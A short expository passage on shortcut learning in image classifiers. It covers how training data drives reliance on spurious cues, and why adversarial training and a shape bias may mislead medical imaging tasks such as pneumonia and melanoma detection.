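Training data may matter more than any of these methods. *Corner Cases* cites a study that ranked ImageNet pictures by their spurious cues and found that a model's reliance on these cues depended more on its training data than on its training method. In Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-9 results, the background gap also depended on the training data.

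The findings on photographs may not apply to medical images. Moayeri and colleagues point to systems for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on marks specific to one hospital. Unlike a stretch of water, such marks can cover few pixels but be so bright that a small perturbation might not hide them. The signs of disease may be faint, in which case adversarial training under an ℓ∞ budget would favour the shortcut.

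A preference for shape is not clearly an advantage in medical imaging. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the argument for shape comes from recognising objects and may not hold for tasks such as detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. If the diagnosis depends on a lesion's texture, a network that has learned to ignore fine detail has lost a core feature. A hospital would have to test for this by comparing standard and adversarially trained networks on images in which the known shortcut has been removed or reassigned.
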